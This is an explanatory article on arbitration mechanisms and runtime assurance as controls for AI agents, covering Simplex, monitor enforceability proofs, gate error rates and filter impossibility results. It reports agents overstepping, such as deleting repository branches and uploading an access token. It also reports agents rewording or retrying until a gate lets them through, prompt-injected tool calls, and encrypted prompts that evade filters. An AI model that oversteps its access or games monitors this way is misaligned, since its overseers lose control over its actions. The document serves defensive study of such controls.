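# Arbitration Mechanisms and Corrective Interventions as Safety Controls for AI Systems: What They Guarantee and How They Fail

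## How one part of a system overrules another

Arbitration mechanisms and corrective interventions are safety controls for AI systems that people want to use but cannot show to be safe in every situation. An arbitration mechanism is the part of a system that decides which of several competing commands, controllers, models or instructions takes effect. A corrective intervention is any step that changes, stops or undoes what an AI system was doing because a person or a program judged it unsafe or wrong. Engineers call the general practice runtime assurance. They monitor a system and intervene to keep it safe while it operates, instead of proving its most complicated part safe beforehand. In AI safety the common word is control. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference, defines control as monitoring a system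 after its creation and intervening where needed.

### The parts, in an office assistant

Consider a language-model assistant that answers an office's email and pays its invoices. A supplier sends a reminder about a bill the office has already paid. The assistant mistakes the reminder for a new invoice and prepares a second payment.

The main system is the model and the tools it uses to send mail and move money. It is capable but unverified, and the office wants to constrain its behaviour. A monitor observes the main system or its surroundings and judges whether to intervene. It might be a short program that compares each payment with the ledger, or a second language model that reads the reminder and the proposed payment together. The arbitration mechanism acts on that judgement by either sending the payment to the bank or handing control to the fallback. The fallback could be a plain form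 that pays only approved invoices, a less capable model, the office manager, or no payment at all.

Designers often put the monitor and the arbitration mechanism into one program, but the two fail differently. A monitor can correctly flag the duplicate payment, and the money can still leave the account if the assistant has a second route to the bank. The safety proof in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that no such route exists. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the arrangement as separating capability from authority. The learned controller proposes actions, but it keeps the authority to carry them out only while the monitor's conditions hold.

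### Before, during and after an action

A gate works before an action takes effect by allowing the action, blocking it or replacing it with another. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes such a gate in the company's programming agent, Claude Code. Where the agent would otherwise have interrupted its user to ask permission, each action goes through a classifier, a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The mistakes at issue are ordinary ones, such as the incidents in Anthropic's internal log in which the model deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to restructure a live database.

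Replacement has two specialised forms. A safety filter, used in continuous control, changes a command by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe. For example, if a drone approaches a wall too fast, the filter slows it slightly and lets it fly on. A shield is a gate that removes unsafe actions from a learning agent's choices. Engineers compute it from a model of the environment.

Once an action is under way, the arbitration mechanism can switch to another controller, route the rest of the task to another model (some commercial chat services do this), hand over to a person, or stop. Stopping is mostly a good default for the office assistant, since a delayed payment costs a late fee at worst. It also suits the laboratory cars in Crenshaw's (2008) *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, which halt when the camera system cannot reliably locate them, but an aircraft in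 flight cannot stop safely. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, call a system fail-safe if a fault in it causes no damage, and they provide a separate safety controller for physical systems that are not fail-safe.

Once an action has been taken, the possible repairs depend on its effects. The office can ask for its duplicate payment back, but it cannot unsend an email and can only send another to apologize. The software itself can also be repaired. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot architecture in which a supervising program beneath the operating system can shut down a part that behaves abnormally and restore a trusted backup copy. The slowest interventions are changing the rules (the manager must now approve any second payment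 to the same supplier within a month) and retraining the model. Neither recovers the money already sent, and retraining also changes the mistakes that the monitor has to detect in the main system.

### The Simplex architecture

Much of this vocabulary comes from the Simplex architecture, developed at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s, originally to let factories and defence systems upgrade their software without halting. Sha and colleagues describe a plant whose line manager refused a tested process improvement because the last change to the control code had brought the process down. The standard protection, running identical software on several computers and taking a majority vote, did not help because of what they call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote the improvement, but if they upgrade the majority and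 the new version has a bug, the system fails.

Simplex lets redundant controllers give different outputs as long as they satisfy the same requirements, just as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep passengers alive. During an upgrade, the new controller first runs beside the old one, with its output monitored but unused, and takes over once that output has settled. If the changeover fails, the system returns to the old controller. The team demonstrated this with an inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor must keep upright, and invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it was running. According to the 1995 report, no bug that the audience inserted at the application level could make the control worse than it had been. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) then demonstrated the method on a deposition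 process from semiconductor manufacturing.

Lui Sha's "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001) set out the general form of the idea. A designer separates the critical requirements from the desirable ones, uses complex software to pursue the desirable ones, and guarantees the critical ones with a component simple enough to verify.

Sha uses the example of sorting a list, where correct order is critical and speed is desirable. A programmer has a fast sorting program that nobody has managed to verify and a bubble sort that is slow but proven. Foo's lecture slides on *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* outline the 2001 version, in which the fast program's output goes through the bubble sort. The bubble sort confirms the order in one pass if the list is already sorted, and otherwise sorts it.

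Sha's later account, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, separates the parts further. A small verified module lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, then checks in a single pass that the result is in order. If the fast program fails this check or a timer runs out first, the bubble sort takes over. The guarantee depends on the restriction to rearranging, because an empty list would also pass the order check. With the restriction in place, the output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that the unverified component could just as well be a person sorting by hand.

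A program can check completely whether a list is sorted with little computation, but often nobody can tell whether a command to a motor or a rudder is correct. Sha therefore uses a weaker test, which rejects any command that might take the system out of the states from which the simple controller can still rescue it and accepts every other command. Those states form the recoverable set. Its boundary is calculated using control theory and lies well inside the boundary of what is permitted. Foo compares this to driving, where braking just before the car hits a wall is too late to prevent a collision. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

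Why should the backup be simple, when a second sophisticated program could do more? Sha's 2001 argument starts from a small model in which reliability over a time *t* is

R(t) = e^(−kCt/E),

where *C* is the complexity of the software, *E* the effort spent on developing it and *k* a constant. Effort is limited, so every additional version takes some away from the others. To put numbers in, let *k*, *t* and *C* be 1 and *E* be 10. A single program then works with probability 0.90. Three programs with a third of the effort each and a majority vote reach only 0.83. Splitting the effort between two programs, with a perfect check that hands over to the second when the first fails, gives 0.97 if both are equally complex and more than 0.99 if the second is a tenth as complex. The calculation takes for granted that the check never errs and that the two programs fail independently, and Sha concedes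 that such assumptions are hard to meet in practice. Most of the gain comes from the check, which is awkward for any application where the check is the weak part.

### Why the idea appeals for AI

If the gate and the fallback are both sound, nobody has to prove that the large learned component is safe. Sha already placed neural networks on the unproven side of the architecture, and Nesti and colleagues treat AI components as untrustworthy by definition. They used a neural controller to run a pendulum and a small rover, and report that switching to the simple controller prevented faults that the neural controller would have caused.

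The architecture's practical appeal is clearest to people who must document safety. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. According to Wan and colleagues, the promise of the architecture is that this argument is about the gate, so a developer can retrain or replace the model without redoing the argument. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) recommends an assurance layer for communication networks on similar grounds, because requiring every model to be fully predictable may be unrealistic.

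However, engineers must still verify the other parts. Sha requires them to show that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple one, that the simple one runs in time, and that it works under all the faults considered. Some AI systems can meet these requirements. In *GURU* (2026), a design for engineering and operations work, a rules engine arbitrates between learned agents and validated algorithms such as collision avoidance. A language-model agent that does office work rarely has such a reliable fallback, and no program can check in one pass that an email is what its sender wanted. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate for changes that agents propose to cloud infrastructure, and concedes that although the gate enforces its procedure, the judgement about meaning remains probabilistic. Learned parts were already used to arbitrate in 1998, when Ferreira and Krogh, in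 *Switching Controllers Based on Neural Networks Estimates of Stability Regions*, used neural networks to decide when a Simplex system should switch.

### Misses and false blocks

An imperfect monitor can let an unsafe action through (a miss) or stop or change an acceptable one (a false block). The counts below come from a stress test of Claude Code's gate, reported in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The testers wrote 128 scenarios around routine jobs such as cleaning up code branches and restarting services, and the agent produced 253 actions. Another language model judged which actions were unsafe, and humans verified its judgments.

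| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 27 | 115 (misses) | 142 |
| Acceptable actions | 22 (false blocks) | 89 | 111 |

The miss rate is 81% (115 of 142 unsafe actions), and the false-block rate is 20% (22 of 111 safe actions). Neither rate measures what share of blocks are justified. That also depends on how common unsafe actions are, and this test contained far more of them than an ordinary working day would.

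In Anthropic's own evaluation, summarised by the website gu-log (2026), the gate missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. If one action in a thousand were unsafe, a gate with these error rates would stop about eight of the ten unsafe actions in every 10,000, but also about forty acceptable ones, so about five out of six interventions would be mistaken. Adding the gate's second stage to its first reduced false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised misses from 6.6% to 17%. The exact size of that increase in misses is uncertain because 17% of 52 cases is only about nine actions.

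### Detection, help and overall safety

A monitor's accuracy measures, at most, how well the monitor detects unsafe actions, though people often quote it as if it settled whether the whole system is safe. In the stress test, only 160 of the 253 actions reached the classifier. The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 misses were actions it never examined, so a better classifier would not have caught them.

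An intervention does not always help. The office's gate may stop payment of a genuine invoice and refer it to a manager who is on holiday, so the invoice goes unpaid. Nesti and colleagues warn that repeatedly switching between two controllers can make a machine unstable, even if each controller works well alone. The fallback may also no longer fit the situation. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a machine responds to commands, and a backup controller designed for the intact machine may then fail.

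Good detection and a helpful fallback do not guarantee that the whole system is safer, because the main system keeps acting after each intervention. In the simplest case, which Wan and colleagues work through, a gate misses 5% of unsafe proposals and the main system makes another proposal after each rejection. If every proposal is unsafe and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that one gets through within *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.05)^k, which is 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty. This can happen without ill intent, for example when an assistant rewords an email until the gate accepts it. If the errors coincide completely, so that a gate that rejects one proposal rejects them all, retrying adds no risk. Real gates presumably fall somewhere between these two cases, and only a closed-loop test, in which the main system keeps acting after an intervention and may respond to it,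 can show where.

The answer also depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. Song and colleagues observe that, depending on this choice, an external filter on a language model can count as part of the system or as a control on it. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a wide boundary and notes that a command can be safe from collisions but still leave the vehicle unable to finish its route on its remaining budget. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) also uses a wide boundary, basing its safety argument on the whole system in which an AI component works.

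No single kind of evidence covers all of this. A proof usually concerns a safety property, which is a rule whose violations can each be recognised at a definite moment, such as "no payment above €5,000 without approval". It can establish that a gate upholds the rule for every possible main system, provided its assumptions hold, but it can't show that the rule was the right one. Experiments measure misses and false blocks, and can compare the same tasks with and without an intervention, though only on tasks the experimenters chose. Records of systems in use show how often a mechanism steps in under real conditions and how often users switch it off. They seldom show what would have happened otherwise. Accident investigators start from a known failure and can trace it through the monitor, arbitration mechanism, fallback and operator, including connections nobody had thought to test, but a single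 accident doesn't show how often such failures occur.

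## Proofs about which rules a gate can enforce

Even if the office assistant's monitor always recognised when the assistant was about to break a rule, it could not enforce some rules. The proofs of this come from computer security, where engineers have long used trusted programs to supervise untrusted ones. They concern sequences of actions and don't depend on what produced them, so they apply to a language model as well as to any other program.

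### Monitors that can only halt a program

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider analysed monitors that follow a program step by step and terminate it when its next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, because they observe only the steps of the current run.

A halting monitor sees only one run of the program, so the rule must be one that each run passes or fails on its own. This excludes a strict ban on leaking a secret, because whether the output reveals the secret depends on what the program would have output if the secret had been different. The monitor also can't allow a violation that a later step might correct, because the program might stop before that step. A partial run that breaks the rule must therefore count as a violation however it continues. If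 the monitor rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps. A rule that meets all these conditions is a safety property.

One of Schneider's examples is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "has not read a file" and "has read a file", and it halts the program if the program tries to send anything in the second state. Another example, from electronic commerce, is a rule that once a customer has paid, the seller's program may do nothing except deliver the service. A monitor can enforce this rule, but it cannot make the seller deliver. The program may stop without delivering, and no one can identify a step at which delivery became impossible.

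A halting monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. One example is the rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because a violation happens at a definite moment, but halting the program cannot prevent the violation because time keeps passing. Schneider notes that the rule becomes enforceable if it counts the program's steps instead of seconds, since a halted program takes no more steps. That version of the rule does not limit how many seconds anyone waits.

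Later work generalized the problem with the clock into a distinction between actions that a monitor can prevent and actions that it can only observe. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), which presents a mathematical theory of gates for language-model agents, lists that work among the most closely related to its own. The office's monitor can prevent a payment or an outgoing email, but it can only observe an incoming email, a manager's withdrawal of a permission, or the end of the working day. It can enforce "Send nothing after six o'clock" because it can block any outgoing email once six has passed. It can't enforce "Answer every supplier within two days" because the violation happens when time runs out, and at that point there is no action for the monitor to block.

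Several of Schneider's monitors can supervise the same program and together enforce all their rules, so a designer can split a complicated policy into simple pieces. A monitor for a stricter rule also enforces every looser rule that follows from it, but it stops some runs that the looser rule allows, and in the extreme case a monitor can enforce every rule by stopping all runs.

In practice, the proof also requires that the program cannot tamper with the monitor and that every relevant step reaches the monitor. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them deep inside it, and that a rule about sending must define "send" to include them all.

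### Monitors that can hold an action back

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker asked what a monitor could do if, besides halting a program, it could suppress the program's actions and insert its own. They call this more powerful monitor an edit automaton.

Their definition of enforcement has two requirements. The monitor must be sound, meaning that everything visible outside the system obeys the rule. It must also be transparent, meaning that a run that already obeys the rule comes out unchanged, or at least equivalent in meaning. Without transparency, a monitor could enforce almost any rule by suppressing everything. Under the strict version of this definition, which requires acceptable runs to come out unchanged, halting monitors enforce the safety properties that a computer can check and that permit the program to do nothing.

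An edit automaton can enforce more rules because it can signal to the program that an action has gone through while holding the action back, then release it once the whole sequence turns out to be acceptable. Databases use a similar method when they collect a set of changes and then write either all of them or none.

A halting monitor can't enforce the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation, because a missing confirmation might still arrive. An edit automaton can enforce it by holding payments back. When the assistant asks to pay a supplier, the automaton reports success but sends nothing to the bank until the confirmation arrives, then sends both together. If the confirmation never arrives, the payment is never sent. The bank therefore receives only confirmed payments, and a run in which the assistant obeyed the rule reaches the bank unchanged.

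Ligatti and colleagues show that this method works for infinite renewal properties, as long as a computer can check the rule on any finite run and the rule permits doing nothing. A rule is an infinite renewal property if an infinite run obeys it exactly when the run so far obeys it at infinitely many points. This condition matters because the monitor releases the actions it has held back whenever the run so far obeys the rule. If an acceptable run had only finitely many such points, the monitor would hold some of its actions forever. If an unacceptable run had infinitely many, the monitor would release every action in it. Every safety property is an infinite renewal property, and so are some rules that are not safety properties, such as "any run that does anything must eventually perform an audit".

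Other reasonable rules fail it. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. A program that always opens the next resource before closing the last obeys this rule, but there is never a moment when everything is closed. The payment monitor would have the same problem if each payment needed its own confirmation and the assistant always requested a new payment before the previous confirmation arrived. The monitor would hold back every payment from then on, although the assistant had done nothing wrong. If the office does not care about the order of its payments, the monitor could release each confirmed payment separately, which the looser definition of transparency would allow.

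Holding back has a more serious limit in practice, because some actions achieve nothing until they reach the outside world. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot hold back an email until it sees what the program does with the reply, since no reply will come until the email is sent. A monitor can hold a payment until a manager approves it, but if the payment rule requires the supplier's receipt, the monitor and the supplier will wait for each other indefinitely, because the supplier cannot acknowledge money that has not arrived. Holding back also causes trouble for actions that depend on timing, such as a purchase at this morning's exchange rate. Insertion is limited too, since a monitor can't insert an action that needs a secret key it does not have.

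### Gates before irreversible actions

Ray starts with a gate like a typical agent's. The gate receives each proposed action just before it takes effect and can allow it, block it or substitute another. It cannot take back an action it has allowed or hold one to release later.

Such a gate cannot enforce the payment rule. In one run, the assistant pays and then confirms. This obeys the rule, so a transparent gate must allow the payment. In another, the assistant pays and never confirms. The two runs are identical up to the moment of payment, so the gate allows the payment again and cannot undo it when no confirmation follows. Substituting another action for the payment doesn't help. If the substitute isn't equivalent, the gate has altered an acceptable run, and if it is equivalent, the same problem remains.

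The general theorem is that, with a perfect judge, a deterministic gate can enforce exactly those safety properties whose acceptable histories it can recognize using the kind of memory it has, such as stored names, flags and running totals. The theorem excludes rules that no run could satisfy. Randomizing the gate's decisions does not let it enforce anything beyond safety properties. Referring blocked actions to a person doesn't either, though Ray proves this only for a person who always returns a safe action.

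A designer who wants confirmed payments can often require the confirmation to come first. "No payment without a prior confirmation" is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it exactly. This rule is stricter because it forbids payments that the manager would confirm afterwards, and whether the office can accept that is a business question.

Ray's running example is an assistant that handles email and payments under a small set of rules. One rule caps how much it may transfer to any recipient in a day. The gate keeps a daily total for each recipient and blocks any transfer that would exceed the cap. The date has to come from a trusted clock, because an assistant that supplied its own dates could get around the cap by reporting a new day. Another rule forbids sending anything after the user has withdrawn access, which the gate can enforce with a single yes-or-no flag. A third rule forbids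 emailing personal data to anyone outside an approved list. The gate can easily check the list, but whether an email contains personal data is a judgement about meaning that can't be made with a counter or flag.

It can be hard to tell whether a set of rules makes sense, even when applying them takes no judgement. An obvious check before using the rules is whether they could ever block anything. Ray proves that no program can answer this for every set of rules if the rules may use two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program, so a program that could always answer the question could also decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible. The gate can still enforce such rules one action at a time.

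The difficulty disappears in a more restricted rule language, where counters only go up and the gate compares them only with fixed numbers. Once a running total passes the largest number in any rule, its exact value no longer matters, so the analysis has only finitely many cases. It can also follow a single recipient instead of all of them, because each has a separate total. This language can express spending caps, quotas, rate limits and withdrawal of access, but not a budget that refunds can top up. This is a decent argument for keeping the language small when writing rules for agents.

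### When the judge can err

Enforcing the rule about personal data requires a judge that reads the email, and such a judge will make mistakes. Suppose it scores each proposed action by how likely it is to be a violation, and the gate blocks every action that scores at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. Each miss rate the office will tolerate has a lowest possible rate of false blocks, and these pairs form a trade-off curve.

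Ray derives the shape of this curve from a statistical result that Neyman and Pearson published in 1933. To get the fewest false blocks for a given miss rate, the gate should calculate, for each possible observation, the ratio of how often it occurs with violations to how often it occurs with acceptable actions. The gate then blocks the observations with the highest ratios, lowering the cutoff until few enough violations get through. No rule that uses the same information can do better. Prompting the judge differently or adding logic to process its answer may bring a gate closer to the curve, but only more information can lower the curve.

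A second judge's score counts as more information, but how much it helps depends on how the two judges' errors overlap. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of violations and wrongly flag 10% of acceptable actions, and a gate blocks any action that either judge flags. By the bounds Ray uses, the gate misses between 0% and 10% of violations and wrongly blocks between 10% and 20% of acceptable actions.

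A gate also has to be able to use the extra information it gets. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of tool calls, which are an agent's requests to carry out an operation. Both calls in a pair requested the same action, but one instruction came from the user and the other from untrusted material the agent had read. A judge that saw only the action could do no better than chance at picking the unauthorised call. When the judges also saw where the instruction came from, a model with 7 billion parameters picked correctly 97% of the time (counting a tied score as half), a model with 3 billion 56%, and one with half a billion 50%. The smallest model gained nothing from the added context, although in theory that context could only improve the best possible gate.

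People often summarize a judge by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen violation a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable action. Ray tested 23 models as judges and found AUCs between 0.66 and 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Three of the judges had almost the same AUC, about 0.81, but their curves differed visibly where false blocks are rare, which is where an office would want to work. A buyer should therefore ask for a particular point on the curve, such as at most 5% misses with at most 10% false blocks.

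The buyer also has to measure the point on the kind of violation it needs to catch. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that Meta released for general use, caught 85% of the violations in a hand-made set of 60 agent actions, with a false-block rate of 9%. It caught only 54% on instructions from AgentDojo, a public test suite for agents, with almost the same false-block rate. Meta trained it to recognise harmful content, but many of the AgentDojo violations are ordinary-looking requests that the user never made.

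Misses add up over a long task as they do over repeated attempts at one action. If the steps are independent, a share *q* of them are violations and the miss rate is β, the earlier formula for the chance of at least one miss becomes, for *H* steps,

1 − (1 − qβ)^H.

With a miss rate of 5% and 20 steps, the chance of at least one miss over the whole task is about 64% if every step is a violation and about 9.5% if one in ten is. The calculation is more useful for working out what miss rate the gate needs. To keep the chance of a miss over the whole task down to 5%, the gate could miss only about 0.26% of violations in the first case and 2.6% in the second. Lowering the miss rate that far means more false blocks, and the trade-off curve shows how many. If the steps are not independent, the formula no longer holds, but the chance of a miss cannot exceed the sum of the chances at each step, which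 is 10% for the agent that violates a rule at one step in ten.

### Why tests without a gate are not enough

This calculation assumes the agent's proposals are fixed, but a real agent may respond to a block. To show how much this can matter, Ray constructs two systems that no ordinary test can distinguish.

Each system makes at most two proposals. The first is a violation with probability *q*, and the judge gives every proposal the same score, so it can't distinguish violations from harmless proposals. If the gate allows the first proposal, the second is harmless in both systems. An engineer who records both systems running without a gate will therefore get statistically identical records, and the judge's error rates will match as well. The systems differ only after a block, when system A makes a harmless proposal and system B proposes another violation with probability *p*.

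The office now demands that no violation ever gets through. Since the score carries no information, the gate has to block the first proposal in both systems. It also has to block the second proposal in system B, but not in system A. If *q* and *p* are both one half, the gate wrongly blocks an average of half an acceptable proposal per task in system A and one in system B. No one could have predicted this twofold difference from the ungated records. Ray concludes that no method of analysis can, in general, determine closed-loop performance from ungated records and the judge's scores alone.

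This impossibility result applies only to a particular kind of evidence. It doesn't apply to an engineer who knows how the agent responds to blocks, or is willing to find out by running it with the gate on. When Ray reran a real agent with gates in place, some failures occurred only in the gated runs.

If the agent's responses are known and the model of them is finite, linear programming, a standard method for minimizing a quantity under a set of constraints, can find the best possible gate. Ray works through a small case. The judge gives a high score to 40% of first proposals, of which 80% are violations, and a low score to the rest, of which 20% are violations. If the gate allows a proposal, the task ends. If it blocks one, the agent tries once more, and the second attempt always gets a low score. However, 60% of second attempts are violations after a blocked high-scoring proposal, compared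 with 2% after a blocked low-scoring one.

Without a gate, 44% of tasks end in a violation. The natural gate blocks proposals with high scores and allows those with low scores. Judging by the first proposals alone, it should reduce violations to 12% of tasks, the share in which the violating proposal has a low score. In the closed loop, where the agent can try again after a block, 36% of tasks still end in a violation, because the agent's second attempts look harmless and the gate allows them. The gate therefore reduces violations by 8 percentage points instead of the predicted 32.

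A gate that remembers what it has blocked does much better. Suppose the office wants violations in at most 5% of tasks. The best gate with a memory blocks an average of 0.55 acceptable proposals per task. The best gate that knows only the current score and whether this is the first or second attempt blocks 0.86, and the best gate with fixed score thresholds blocks 1.14. These numbers are invented and don't show how often real agents behave like this, but they suggest that a gate loses useful information when it judges a second attempt without considering the first.

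### A certificate from known violations

An office that doesn't know its judge's trade-off curve can still get a statistical guarantee if it has a collection of past violations. Ray shows how to do this with conformal risk control. The office has the judge score the known violations, then sets the gate's threshold low enough that it would have blocked almost all of them. The theorem gives the threshold needed to keep the chance of a violation getting through during a task below a chosen target. It needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

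The guarantee does require the past violations to be representative in a strong sense. If someone mixed the violations the agent will propose in future with the collected ones, nobody should be able to tell which were which. New kinds of work can break this condition, as can retraining the model or a long task in which the agent's situation drifts. Blocking can also break it if the agent's second attempts differ from its first ones. The guarantee is also an average over all the collections the office might have gathered, so an unlucky collection can produce a threshold that performs worse than the target, and the office would have no way of knowing.

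When its assumptions hold, the method works as intended. Ray tested it on 20-step tasks, using an artificial judge with known error rates. With a target of 5%, violations got through in 4.9% of tasks.

In Ray's main test on real data, all 23 judges scored 132 instructions from AgentDojo, of which 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 stood for violations. At a target of 5%, every judge's gate blocked everything, because there were too few violations. Ray split the 35 into two halves, one to set the threshold and one to test it, so at most 18 were available to set it. If those 18 and the next violation are interchangeable, the next one has a 1 in 19 chance of getting the lowest score. That is 5.3%, so no threshold based on 18 examples can guarantee 5%, and the gate has to block everything however good the judge is. One more example would have lowered the chance to 5% and made a threshold possible.

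Longer tasks require more examples. The simplest version of the method divides the target equally among the steps, so a 5% target over 20 steps requires at least 399 known violations. Ray also gives a version that avoids this growth by treating each whole task as one example, but it requires past tasks as a whole to be interchangeable with future ones.

At looser targets, the results begin to depend on the quality of the judge. With a target of 10% on the AgentDojo instructions, Gemma 2 9B, an openly available model that Ray used as the reference judge, missed about 1% of violations but still blocked 78% of acceptable instructions. At 20% it missed about 14%, but the uncertainty range reached 26%, so the data could not confirm that it met the target. These judges saw only the instructions, without the conversation around them, which surely made their task harder. The hand-made set of 60 agent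 actions was easier. The table shows the share of acceptable actions in that set that the gate blocked, for four sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model.

| Target for misses | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 100% | 58% | 3% | 4% |
| 20% | 100% | 15% | 3% | 0% |

The top row again results from too few examples. In the other rows, the smallest model can meet the safety target only by blocking everything, while the two largest meet it with few false blocks. With so few actions, the exact percentages deserve little weight. But the contrast between the rows shows that a gate can have a valid certificate and still be useless, and a reader can't tell unless the false-block rate is reported alongside the certificate.

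### Filters that are weaker than the model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue that for some language models, no one can build an external filter that catches practically everything. They consider filters that screen the prompts going into a model and filters that screen its outputs.

Their main theorem is that, for some models, there are harmful prompts that no filter can tell from ordinary ones if the filter must run much faster than the model and its designers cannot look inside the model. This holds even if the designers can experiment with the model as much as they like before the filter is used. The theorem also requires the filter to let ordinary prompts through, since otherwise it could reject everything.

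The proof relies on the cryptographic assumption that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a message that its sender can seal quickly but that nobody can open without a long computation. In the proof, the model does enough computing to open the puzzle and the filter does not, so the contents affect the model without the filter being able to read them. Further theorems cover filters that can run for longer but still cannot break encryption. These theorems require the model to cooperate with whoever writes the harmful prompts.

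The result for outputs is stronger in one respect, because it holds even for filters that do more computing than the model. For every model there is another, about equally fast, that produces harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's. The proof constructs the standard for "harmful" together with the model, and the filter has no access to that standard. Ball and colleagues give a more practical example, a complicated business plan that cuts costs by recommending the exclusion of certain kinds of client, so subtly that a reader may not see the harm.

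These theorems are worst-case results. They establish that such models can exist, and Ball and colleagues admit that the one in their main proof may behave in a contrived way. They argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have become real ones before, and cite a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that looked like a theoretical curiosity until it led to the theft of more than $60 million in 2016. That is a fair reason not to promise that a filter will work for every possible model. But the theorems don't show how often a given filter fails on a given model, and they have little bearing on ordinary mistakes that involve no encryption, such as when the office assistant takes a reminder for a new invoice.

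The assumption that the filter must be much faster than the model is more open to dispute. Ball and colleagues defend it by asking why anyone who had a trustworthy filter as capable as the model would use the untrusted model at all, and who would check the filter. This defense is persuasive if the filter has to judge harm in general, but less so if it makes one narrow check. A program that compares a payment with the ledger, for example, needs none of the model's other abilities.

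Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay looked for such a limit in practice in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026). They put simple filters around existing language models and found that giving the filters more attempts reduced harmful outputs but never eliminated them. This is weak evidence because they identified harm largely by keywords.

### Rules that a gate can check on the action itself

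Ball and colleagues concede that output filters are trivial to build where it is easy to determine whether an output is harmful. A program can check a spending cap by adding up the day's transfers, and hidden meaning in the assistant's reasoning does not change the total. In Ray's example, the gates for the spending cap and for withdrawn access do not use the judge, so its errors cannot affect them. Ray therefore advises designers to put every rule that a program can check exactly into such a gate, and to keep the fallible judge for the rest. The impossibility results also do not contradict Sha's claim for the Simplex architecture, because its gate only has to test each command against a calculated boundary.

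Existing systems suggest that the approach is practical. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. AgentSpec, a small language for writing rules about agents' actions, prevented unsafe executions in more than 90% of test cases with programming agents. Agent-C checks rules about the order of actions, such as a rule that an agent must do one thing before another, and achieved perfect compliance on simulated retail and airline tasks.

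Bensalem and colleagues stress that a gate can only check what is known when it acts, even when its rules are exact. In their example, a care robot is told to visit three rooms. A gate can check the plan against the house rules before the robot sets off, but it can't detect then that one of the rooms will be closed for a clinical procedure when the robot arrives, so somebody has to place another check at that room.

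A gate can also enforce a rule exactly and still allow the harm the rule was meant to prevent. The office could forbid paying the same invoice number twice, and a gate would enforce this without exception. It would stop the duplicate payment if the supplier's reminder repeated the original number. But if the reminder carried a new reference number and the assistant entered that instead, the gate would allow the payment, because the rule only forbids repeated invoice numbers.

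## Proofs about backup controllers, safety filters and shields

A gate that blocks a payment leaves the money where it is, but a car keeps moving after a gate rejects a command, so the gate has to act while the car can still avoid danger. Sha's Simplex architecture does this by testing each command against the recoverable set, the states from which the system can still be kept safe. Engineers have proved guarantees for this method and two related ones, safety filters and shields. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings.

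### Switching while a rescue is still possible

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the states that break no rule now from the smaller set of states in which the system can keep obeying the rules. A car heading for a wall at 160 km/h from sixty centimetres away is only in the larger set, because it hasn't hit the wall yet but can no longer avoid it.

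A car at speed *v* that can brake at a rate *a* needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At a distance *d* from the wall, its state is therefore recoverable if

v² ≤ 2ad.

At 20 m/s (72 km/h) with braking of 8 m/s², the car stops in 25 m. If detecting the wall and applying the brakes takes 0.2 seconds, the car covers another 4 m first, so the decision to brake must come at least 29 m from the wall. Setting the switch at 30 m leaves a margin of 1 m.

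A Simplex gate uses a model to predict the state that a proposed command would lead to, and switches to the fallback if that state is not recoverable. If the system starts in a recoverable state, every command the gate accepts keeps it in one. The fallback does too, since a car that can still stop in time can also do so after a moment's braking. No recoverable state is unsafe, so the system stays safe. This proof holds however the main system chooses its commands.

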